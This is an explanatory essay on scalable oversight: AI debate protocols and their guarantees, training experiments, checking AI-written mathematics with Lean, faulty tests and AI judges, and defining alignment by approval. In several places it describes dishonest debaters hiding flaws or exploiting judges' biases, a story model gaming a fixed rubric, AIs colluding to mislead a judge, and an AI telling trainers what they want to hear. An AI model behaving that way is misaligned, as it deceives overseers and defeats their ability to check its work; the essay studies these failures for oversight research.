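The weights need not be equal. Suppose a drug needs a clean safety record and at least two favourable trials out of three, and Alice says it has a clean record and three favourable trials. One error about safety would overturn her claim, but it would take two errors about the trials. Bob gives safety a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. He therefore picks safety 40% of the time and each trial 20%.

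With stability ρ and d rounds, a false claim loses at least once in ρᵈ debates on average. For stability 4 and five rounds, it has at least a 1/1,024 chance of losing each debate. An honest Alice never loses if she has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims, so a single loss means that either her claim is false or she has failed to find such an argument. After about 4,700 debates, there is at least a 99% chance that a false claim has lost at least once. Running that many debates is a lot of work for one question, but much less than checking all 248,832 final claims.

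The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. First, its guarantee applies to every individual question, while the earlier one was an average over many. Second, honesty is a dominant strategy for both AIs, meaning it is their best choice whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same written procedure against every Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate he may have to change his estimates to defeat a dishonest Alice who changes her strategy.

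This also helps when Alice knows more than Bob. One commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that prover-estimator debate needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. In the new protocol, Alice gains nothing from knowing where the flaw is, because she can influence the lottery only through the weights, which already allow for the worst possible errors.

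Bob hardly argues in this protocol. He has to understand how the parts of the argument support the whole, but he doesn't need to know anything about drugs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions a related protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that needs no opponent when the result would hold even if a small share of the human answers were wrong. Much of the protection seems to come from how robust the argument is, and less from the contest between two AIs.

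### Why no similar protocol can do much better

The paper calls its protocol instance-optimal, meaning that on every question, not only the hardest ones, no protocol for such arguments that treats people as a black box needs substantially fewer human judgements. The count includes judgements that Bob looks up or predicts for himself, so the result doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, which puts only one question to a person.

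Suppose every claim in a five-level argument is like the drug example, with 12 subclaims, eight of them true, and wrongly judging two of those eight is enough to overturn it. Following only the true subclaims leads to 8⁵, or 32,768, judgements at the bottom level, and just 2⁵, or 32, false ones can overturn the main conclusion. If these could be anywhere among the 32,768, a checker who looks at one judgement has about a 1/1,024 chance of finding a false one. The paper proves that no method of choosing questions avoids this problem. A checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, must look at 820 or more judgements.

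The proof assumes that all the final judgements are separate questions. Its limit holds even when the checker has an honest Bob and can study the whole argument.

A better protocol would have to use something the proof leaves out. It might exploit Bob's ability to answer the same questions as Alice, or some regularity in how people judge. According to the paper, methods like sum-check, which need a written formula, are unlikely to work for human judgement.

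### Subclaims the AI can answer

Both protocols require an honest Alice to know the correct answer to every subclaim that may come up. She may be right about the main question and still fail this condition, as an expert who relies on intuition would.

Irving explained in the comments on the 2025 post why the theorem needs this condition. Alice could restate her problem in the kind of algebra that sum-check uses, where one false statement conflicts with many others. That would give her argument plenty of supporting evidence and make it stable. But the new subclaims would be about quantities that no AI could feasibly calculate, so although a stable argument would exist, nobody could give it.

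Alice also chooses how to word her subclaims, so she could exploit biases in how people judge them. Another commenter gave the example of people who always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human verdict or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and said it could make even a full evaluation of the argument unsafe. The newer protocol has the same weakness, since it also ends with a person judging a subclaim that Alice wrote.

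### Training that reaches the equilibrium

The theorems are about AIs that play well, and give little indication of whether training will produce them. In prover-estimator debate, the reward for honesty may be very small compared with the random variation in scores. If Alice's score typically varies by 0.1 from one debate to the next, it takes about 170,000 debates to reduce the random error in her average to 1/4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

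Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train two small language models this way. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of up to several thousand words, and larger models judged the final claims. Bob learned after every batch of debates, and Alice after every fifth batch. Guan and Hou started with models of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and later tried three and eight billion.

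Neither AI learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% in the smallest model, and his probabilities didn't become steadily more accurate at any model size. Alice's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and in the smallest model her behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

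Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment is too limited to establish this. The models were small even by the standards of the time, the debates were shallow, and none of the tests included deliberately hidden flaws. If a model can't split a claim into relevant parts, we can't use it to test whether the protocol rewards doing so honestly. They also trained Bob on correct labels for the subclaims, which nobody would have for the tasks that debate is meant to supervise. The experiment does show that models won't necessarily learn to play the right game just because it has been set up for them.

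The newer protocol may be easier to train because each AI's best strategy doesn't depend on the other's. Bob's part is a fixed calculation, so he may need little training beyond learning how an argument's parts support its conclusion. But Alice still has to find stable arguments and answer their subclaims. Her reward for honesty is also small again if a false claim loses only once in 1,024 debates.

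*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), lists what debate needs to reliably reward the right behaviour: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and some guarantee of exploration, meaning that the model tries the behaviour that training is supposed to reward. No scoring rule can teach Alice to use a stable, honest argument if she never tries one.

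## How well do people, tests and AI judges check answers in practice?

Most of the protocols described so far end with a small question that someone has to answer correctly. Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to do this, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing AI-written mathematics faster than people could read it.

### The mathematics manuscripts

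In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company said at least five of its ten attempts were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts had rejected one attempt OpenAI had been confident in.

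Specialists can read ten proofs, but on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

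A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

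These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof.

Even specialists have been slow to reach a verdict, neither approving nor rejecting many of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. He warned that acceptance would take time. Another mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of these texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A third reported that a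 colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The more wrong proofs it wrote, the less readers can trust the unchecked results. If it wrote wrong proofs for 3,600 of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI's own filters let through 1% of them, 36 of the 372 results in the collection would be wrong, or almost one in ten. The real filters may be much better or much worse.

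### What a Lean proof leaves for people to check

Whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on how many wrong proofs the model tried first. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, it released a Lean proof for each and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

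Lean can accept a proof of a formal statement that doesn't match the original question. For example, no whole number below 5 gives 0 when you subtract 5 from it, since 3 − 5 is −2. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. If someone carelessly translates the question of whether such a number exists using natural numbers, the answer becomes "yes", and Lean accepts a one-line proof. An expert would notice this mistake at once, but similar mistakes are harder to notice in a statement about fluid flow, which may depend on dozens of definitions, each with its own conventions.

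*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this is much less work than checking the proofs, because a reader who trusts Lean can skip the argument and read only the final statement and the definitions behind it.

A dispute over a physics proof shows why someone must check that a computer-verified proof establishes the intended claim. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. The group of physicists that OpenAI had asked to oversee the release later published the Lean code with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, accepts that the code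 proves something but argues that it proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. If the post is right, the announcement is misleading even though the computer checked the proof correctly.

The written paper may also differ from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

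Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's most prominent result, a September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker claim. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They object that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they don't say that the proof is wrong.

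The mismatch probably doesn't undermine the main theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to people who want to use the mathematics, because a researcher who borrows the lemma from the paper would rely on a version that no computer has checked.

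Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. The theorem covers all possible texts, including very unclear ones. In practice, a judge can refuse an unclear passage and ask the writer for a clearer one, just as it can refuse a program that might not halt.

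One of OpenAI's October claims is about the gap between finding an answer and checking it. OpenAI says its model has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the hypothesis that the time needed to solve the switch problem, 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with the number of switches. It has released the model's output for experts to study. If the disproof holds, finding a correct setting is easier than most theorists believed. This would not prove that P equals NP, because the number of steps could still grow faster than every fixed power of n.

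### Tests that reject correct answers

Programmers rarely write formal proofs. They usually rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests can miss bugs, which is a failure of soundness and the error people mostly worry about. They can also reject correct programs, which is a failure of completeness.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required the same implementation details as the programmer's fix, and others checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

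OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the rate of faulty tests across the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 would have faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a pass could partly reflect memory rather than the coding ability that people had for years taken the scores to measure.

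People wrote most of those tests, but language models increasingly write tests too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that models are much worse at this than at judging programs one at a time. The study used short programming exercises that already had thorough tests, and treated those tests as the truth. It scored each model's judgements with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model accepts most correct programs and few wrong ones. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.90. When the same models wrote tests for the exercises, the tests accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. Like some of the tests in OpenAI's audit, they enforced unstated requirements.

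A simpler experiment helps explain why. The researchers gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 at judging and 0.48 at listing, while a model with three billion parameters scored 0.60 and 0.26. Bigger models did better at both tasks, but the gap between judging and listing hardly narrowed.

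The models did understand the rules. When Chen and colleagues asked them for a short program that applied the rule, the programs scored about 0.99. But the models were bad at working out everything a rule allows, and a set of tests or an answer key depends on that.

Most of the errors were right answers missing from the answer key. These are hard for a reviewer to catch because she has to think of the missing answer herself, while a wrong answer is there for her to see. A claim that the key is complete covers every case, like a claim that code has no bugs. When the researchers planted both kinds of error, models noticed the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

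One remedy is to run each set of tests on a program known to be correct and discard the set if the program fails. This cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the test sets survived. Chen and colleagues then repaired the discarded sets by running the correct program and copying its results into the tests, which gave them three to eleven times as many usable sets. The discarded sets had good inputs but wrong expected outputs. Both remedies need a correct program, which people won't have for a task that only the AI can do.

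These results come mainly from open models of modest size, which wrote their answers in one attempt without reasoning first. Reasoning helped much more with the word lists than with code. On the lists, it cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to almost nothing. On code, it cut the gap for one of Anthropic's Opus models from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Stronger models may close the gap altogether, but a developer who lets a model write the tests should still measure it.

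### Do language models verify better than they generate?

Many training methods assume that a language model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. If so, the model can grade its own attempts and learn from the best. But a model may score higher at verification only because the answers are easier to guess. A guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but almost never when the model has to name a disease's cure.

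In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested the models throughout training. A model could generate a fact if it answered "What is the cure?" correctly. It could verify the fact if it accepted the right cure and rejected a wrong one, so always answering "yes" didn't count.

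Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. For a while, some verified the facts well but could generate almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, but later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models forgot how to produce an answer sooner than how to recognise it. Models from OpenAI and Google showed a similar pattern on real facts. They could do both for well-documented facts, such as recent share prices, and often neither for obscure ones, such as old lottery numbers. For facts between these extremes, they were better at verifying than generating.

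The order reversed when a fact changed. Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. They had become better at generating the fact than at verifying it, because the training data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

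News and documentation often work this way, since they describe what is true now without listing everything that no longer is. After a software library changes, a model could write correct code for the new version and still approve code written for the old one. The coding AI in the pull request made this mistake when it cited documentation for the wrong version, and a judge with the same training might well repeat it.

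*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap between producing and judging in short fiction, which has no right answers as factual questions do. A small model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the chosen stories better than stories the small model had written in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from, and it was greater when a larger model wrote them. This shows that the small model was better at judging stories than at writing them, provided we accept GPT-5.2's judgments as the standard.

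Using this taste for training was harder. When the researchers rewarded a model for scoring well against a fixed list of criteria, its score rose steadily until it was nearly perfect. But by the outside standard, its stories stopped improving after a few hundred training steps, so most of the rise in score didn't reflect better stories. The model had learned what the judge rewarded under those criteria rather than how to write better.

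Motwani and colleagues got further by asking the judge which of two stories was better, instead of asking for a score, and by adding a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model could exploit the old ones. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This human comparison is the only part of the evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge.

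### Debates about digits and stories

Debate is supposed to help when a judge's own taste or knowledge is not enough. Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image-recognition program that could see only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

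The debaters in this game could only choose which pixels to show. They couldn't lie about a pixel or make arguments. The result shows that competition can make a selection of evidence more informative, but it gives little evidence about whether the same holds for arguments in words.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first tests of debate in words, using multiple-choice questions about long stories. People who knew the story wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who hadn't read the whole story chose between the two answers. Seeing passages that people had picked from the story made the judges more accurate, but reading the arguments didn't. A second study by the same group added a round of counter-arguments, and the judges still didn't improve.

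Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were also people, but they argued back and forth at greater length and could show the judge verified quotations from the story. The judges were right 84% of the time. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Judges with one adviser were right 74% of the time, although their conversations were longer. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but less accurate when advisers were more skilled.

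Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Without help or access to the story, human judges were right 60% of the time, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 48% of the time. After reading a debate, the humans were right 88% of the time and the models 76%. A single adviser helped less than a debate did. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as Irving and colleagues had hoped.

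Comparing debate with a single adviser is a less demanding test than it looks. If the adviser lies half the time, a judge gains nothing by simply believing him, so she has to detect the lies on her own. Better results with debate show that adding an opponent helps her, but not that she does better than she would without AI. To establish that, we need the accuracy of a judge who answers alone.

### A hidden text or a missing ability

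In the story experiments, the judge was weak only because she couldn't read the story. She understood English as well as the debaters did, so they could close this gap in information by showing her the right sentence. If they disagreed about whether a character had left the ship, for example, one genuine sentence from the story could settle it.

A gap in ability is different from a gap in information. Some of the mathematicians who opened OpenAI's manuscripts couldn't say whether the proofs were right, even though they had the full text. A debater couldn't have helped them by quoting from it, and would have had to lead them through reasoning they couldn't follow unaided.

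In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used strong language models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. Some tasks hid a text from the judge. In the mathematics, coding and logic tasks, nothing was hidden, so the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped on tasks with a hidden text but had mixed results on the others.

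This is the most important qualification to the earlier successes. Most of the gain in the story experiments may have come from showing the judge parts of a text she lacked, as the selected passages did in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. If so, the 88% accuracy measures how well debaters choose quotations, and we can't expect the same accuracy when the judge has the full argument but doesn't understand it.

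The story experiments also couldn't produce the kind of obfuscated argument that worried Barnes and Christiano, because a debater who has the whole story can find the passage that refutes any false claim about it. Such arguments appeared in the physics debates of 2019 and 2020, which did involve a gap in ability.

Still, gaps in information are a real problem. Lechner and colleagues expect them to be the main gap between AIs and people, and the pull-request dispute depended on a single missing fact. Debate seems well suited to such cases, but much of what an AI has learned is like an expert's intuition and isn't in any document it could quote.

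In the 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people who already had opinions about COVID-19 and climate change to assess claims on these topics. The participants first talked either to two AIs that disagreed or to one AI, and those who heard both sides judged the claims more accurately. This suggests that debate may help people overcome the bias of their existing beliefs. However, the researchers needed claims whose truth was already known, and experts had settled these without the help of a debate.

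In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in strength grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to catch the other out, and measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. They then fitted curves to the results to estimate how often the weaker side would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger. In chess, a player rated 400 points lower scores about one point in eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in code. They expected all four rates to fall as the gap widened further. These figures depend on the fitted curves and the rules of each game, so they are better evidence that success falls as the gap widens than of the exact rates.

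Results on training are also mixed. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a language model to win debates against itself about stories the judge couldn't see. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not when a single adviser was trained to persuade them. Guan and Hou's small models, by contrast, barely learned to play prover-estimator debate. The story debates were a simpler game, in which quoting the story was a good move from the start, so we can't tell from that result whether models would learn to build the stable arguments that the newer protocols need.

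A fairer test of debate would hide nothing from the judge and use questions that she can't answer herself but that someone can mark afterwards. The mathematics manuscripts nearly meet these conditions. Two models could debate whether a written proof is correct in front of mathematicians from another field, and the organisers could compare the verdicts with the Lean proofs. But they would first have to check that the Lean code followed the written argument, since Lean can verify a theorem even if the written proof is faulty.

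## For which outputs does a definition of alignment by approval give a verdict?

Many of the mathematicians who opened OpenAI's manuscripts neither approved nor rejected them. If alignment means approval, whether those manuscripts count as aligned depends on what "the judge would approve" means.

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an early version of the definition, which he called approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it expects its operator would rate highest after long thought. In chess, it plays the moves its operator thinks are good, even if it can see better ones. Christiano thought this was worth accepting because the agent would fail gracefully. An operator too apathetic to rate actions carefully gets a half-hearted assistant, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who could correct it.

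The agent's choice also depends on how the operator expresses approval. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes its operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the operator would instead rate a safe detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, the agent takes the detour. The operator wants the same thing in both cases, but only the second way of rating reflects how bad a collapse would be.

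The table compares five versions of the definition by whether a verdict exists, whether it is correct, and whether training can produce outputs that the judge correctly approves.

| An output is aligned if... | Does a verdict exist? | Is it correct? | Can training reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the judge approves it alone, within a fixed time | Yes, if we count silence as rejection | Only where she can settle the question herself | Often, but training also rewards errors she misses |
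| some witness would convince her | Yes, if we limit the witness's length | Only if no false witness would convince her | Only if the AI can find both the output and the witness |
| its defender can force a win in a debate | Yes, if the debate is finite, the judge is deterministic and the roles are fixed | For any problem in PSPACE, if the judge suits the problem | Not in general, because optimal play may take too much computation |
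| its defender wins a debate between AIs with limited computing power | Only once we specify the AIs and their resources | Not if a flaw stays hidden; safer protocols reject some correct outputs | Sometimes, but nobody has shown this for the safer protocols |
| she would approve it with unlimited time | Not always | Yes, if her method is sound and she reaches a verdict | Only through a cheaper substitute for her verdict |

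### A judge with a deadline

An unaided judge with a deadline always gives a verdict if we decide in advance to count silence as rejection. If she would accept a pull request on Monday but reject it on Friday, we can specify the day or ask whether she would accept it more than half the time. With these rules, the definition gives a verdict for every output, but that verdict can be wrong, as when she approves code with a bug she had no time to find.

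Adding a witness makes the definition more ambiguous. It could mean that the judge approves after reading the explanation the AI gives. The same code might then be aligned when one model submits it and misaligned when another model explains it badly. Or it could mean that some explanation exists that would convince her. NP works this way, but it requires a check that no false witness can pass, and a tired reviewer can't guarantee that. Some thousand-word explanation would probably persuade her that broken code works, and under this reading the broken code is aligned.

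A critic of Christiano's proposal gave the extreme case of an agent that tries every possible sequence of actions on a simulation of its operator. It would eventually find one whose description brainwashes the operator into approving it. The reply was that a long enough search will indeed find actions the operator misjudges, and that ideally the operator should be smarter than the process that suggests them.

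### Every finite debate has a winner

Suppose a debate between Alice and Bob has a fixed number of statements, each of limited length, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. We can then find who wins under optimal play by working backwards from the end. We first label every possible complete transcript with its winner. If Bob speaks last, the position before his final statement is a win for him if at least one of his options leads to a transcript he wins. Otherwise it is a win for Alice. We label the earlier positions in the same way until we reach the start. The label there shows which of the two can force a win, and such a player exists even though nobody could carry out this labelling for a real debate.

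This argument holds even if the judge is bad. Suppose Alice speaks first and may defend either "yes" or "no". If the judge always believes the first speaker, Alice can force a win whichever answer she defends, and if the judge always believes the last speaker, she can't force a win with either. Each debate has a definite winner, but the two debates together don't determine one answer. We therefore have to fix in advance who speaks first and which answer she defends.

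Lechner and colleagues exclude such judges by definition. In their model, the correct answer to each question is the only one that can survive every possible reply. A real person may not meet this condition, and to be sure that she did, we would have to know every way her debates could go.

A judge who tosses coins gives each debater a probability of winning, so the definition also needs a threshold, such as one half.

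### When the winner depends on the hardware

If the debaters have limited computing power, the winner may depend on how much each of them has. Suppose Alice's code fails on exactly one of 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and Bob can test a million inputs a second. In an hour, he has about a 0.3% chance of finding the failure, so the judge almost certainly approves the code. In 13 days, he can test every input, and the judge rejects it. Since the code and the judge are the same in both cases, "what the judge would approve after a debate" has no single answer until we specify how long Bob has.

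Giving both AIs the same resources doesn't remove the problem. Alice can make the code depend on 20 more true-or-false conditions, which takes her little effort but multiplies Bob's work by about a million. He would then need around 37,000 years to test everything. Bob could also gain the advantage if he found a shortcut.

We can get a definite verdict again by specifying the models, their computing power and the rules. But an output may then count as aligned in January and misaligned in June because a better opponent has been released. This is awkward for a definition, because the code hasn't changed, though it is tolerable if we treat approval as evidence, since evidence often changes when people look harder. We could require the output to withstand every possible opponent, but then the definition would depend on optimal play again.

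### A judge with unlimited time

Suppose a judge has unlimited time to decide whether a program ever halts. She can run it, so she eventually approves every program that halts. But no algorithm can answer the question for every program, so if she follows a fixed method that is never wrong, she will never reach a verdict on some programs that run forever.

The definition could instead use the opinion she eventually settles on. Suppose she assumes that a program never halts, and changes her mind only if it does. She changes her mind at most once, and her final opinion is right for every program. But while a program is still running, she may be unable to tell whether her current opinion is final. The definition now has a correct answer in every case, but in some cases nobody will ever be able to confirm it.

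A deadline of a hundred years would guarantee a verdict, but she would wrongly reject a program that halts a day later.

Long reflection may also change the judge. Christiano worried that someone who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or even become convinced she was living in a simulation. He suggested asking what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions. Her answer would be easier to predict, but a few hours isn't enough to read the 10,000-clause contract. If we give her the thousand hours required, we have to assume that her standards for a good clause stay the same.

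### Facts that never reach the judge

Some facts leave no evidence that the judge could ever see. Suppose the contractor who tosses a coin for the lottery does so in private, and may or may not memorise the results. Either way, she hands over the same string and denies having memorised it. If all the judge's evidence is the same in both cases, the verdict must be the same too, however much time the judge has, so it will be wrong in one of them.

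Two AIs that watched the contractor could debate whether she memorised the string, but they couldn't narrow the dispute to something the judge can look up. The judge would still pick a winner, but that choice wouldn't depend on whether she had memorised it.

In 2020 Christiano described a broader category, inaccessible information. He informally defined a fact as accessible if people can check it directly, or if they can train an AI on facts they can check and the simplest AI that gets those right also gets this one right. For example, you can check what your bank statement says, but it is harder to check how much money you really control. You can see what is on your computer screen, but not necessarily whether someone has broken into the computer.

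An AI may know facts that people can't check, because they help it predict the ones people can. Suppose we train it to say whether computers have been broken into. We reward correct answers where we can check them, and plausible, consistent answers where we can't. The AI could learn to report what it believes, or to give the answer it predicts its trainers would rate highest. Christiano argued that once an AI understands its training well enough, the second strategy scores at least as well as the first. It may also be simpler to learn, because the AI doesn't have to translate its internal picture of the computer into words.

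A serious problem with defining alignment by approval is that an AI that tells its trainers what they want to hear always gets their approval, so all its answers count as aligned, including the false ones. Giving the judge more time, or having a rival AI argue against the answer, helps only if she can get some evidence that the answer is false.

A commenter asked how much the second route to accessible information helps. If people can't check the new answers, they can't tell an AI that has generalised correctly from one that hasn't. Christiano replied that he meant cases where the AI's answers are in fact correct. So by his definition, a fact can be accessible even if nobody knows they can trust the AI's answer.

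### Knowledge without an argument

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a neural network on a few hundred days of observations of the planets, and it learns to predict their positions many days ahead.

An astronomer in this world can check a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true. But if she asks why Mars will be in a certain place, the network may not be able to produce an argument. Redoing its arithmetic by hand wouldn't tell her why the number is right. The network's predictions are based on patterns in the data, much as the physicist trusts a method because it has worked before.

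She can still approve predictions based on the network's record. If all 1,000 of its past predictions were right, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar questions is below 0.3%. But the record is much weaker evidence for a new kind of question, such as where Mars would go if another large body passed close to it. She can give a verdict on that question too, but she has neither the record nor an argument to support her verdict.

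Christiano worried more about plans. People may want to know whether a plan will leave them in a good position next year, which depends on things like which technologies are valuable and who is manipulating whom. Much of what an AI knows about these things may be like the network's knowledge of the planets. He therefore doubted that debate or amplification could solve the alignment problem on their own.

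### A judge can confirm answers that training doesn't teach

Even if a judge would approve only the right answer, the AIs still have to learn it from her verdicts. Lechner and colleagues model this as a long series of rounds. In each round, a question arrives, one AI proposes an answer and argues for it, and a second AI replies. Both see which answer the judge favours. They never see the correct answer, and they don't know in advance how the judge decides, because knowing that would give them every correct answer.

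One of their examples repeats a single yes-or-no question. The first AI gives an answer and one of two arguments. If it picks the good argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the second AI replies. If it picks the bad one, the judge gives whichever answer the second AI supports. If the second AI always contradicts the first, the first loses until it combines the right answer with the good argument. On average, it tries 1.5 of the three other combinations before finding this one, and it makes no mistakes afterwards.

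Suppose the second AI always agrees. If the first AI starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, it wins every round and has no reason to change. It starts this way a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, no matter how long training lasts.

If we rate the second AI only by how many rounds it could lose in the worst case, always agreeing is as good as any other strategy, because a perfect first AI would beat every opponent in every round. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses the second AI could have avoided, which makes contradiction the better choice. Ordinary training, which rewards the second AI for each win, would probably have a similar effect.

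Even with this correction, AIs that compete can learn less than AIs that cooperate. In another example, there is one easy question, whose answer the judge reveals whatever the AIs say, and endless hard questions, whose correct answer is always "no". To defend "no" successfully, the first AI has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, and it has to guess afresh each time. Against a good opponent, it can't expect to win more than half of these rounds. An AI that wants only to limit its worst-case losses to half can therefore keep guessing on the easy question too. If the easy question comes up every time, that AI is wrong half the time, although it could have learned the answer from one verdict. Two AIs that work together to avoid mistakes would make at most one mistake.

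Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating AIs. But their cooperating AIs both already aim to find the correct answer, an aim that oversight is supposed to produce. Two AIs that shared some other goal could agree to mislead the judge. Their examples also depend on AIs that consider only the worst case. These examples prove that a good judge and well-designed incentives don't guarantee learning, but not that debate usually fails to teach.

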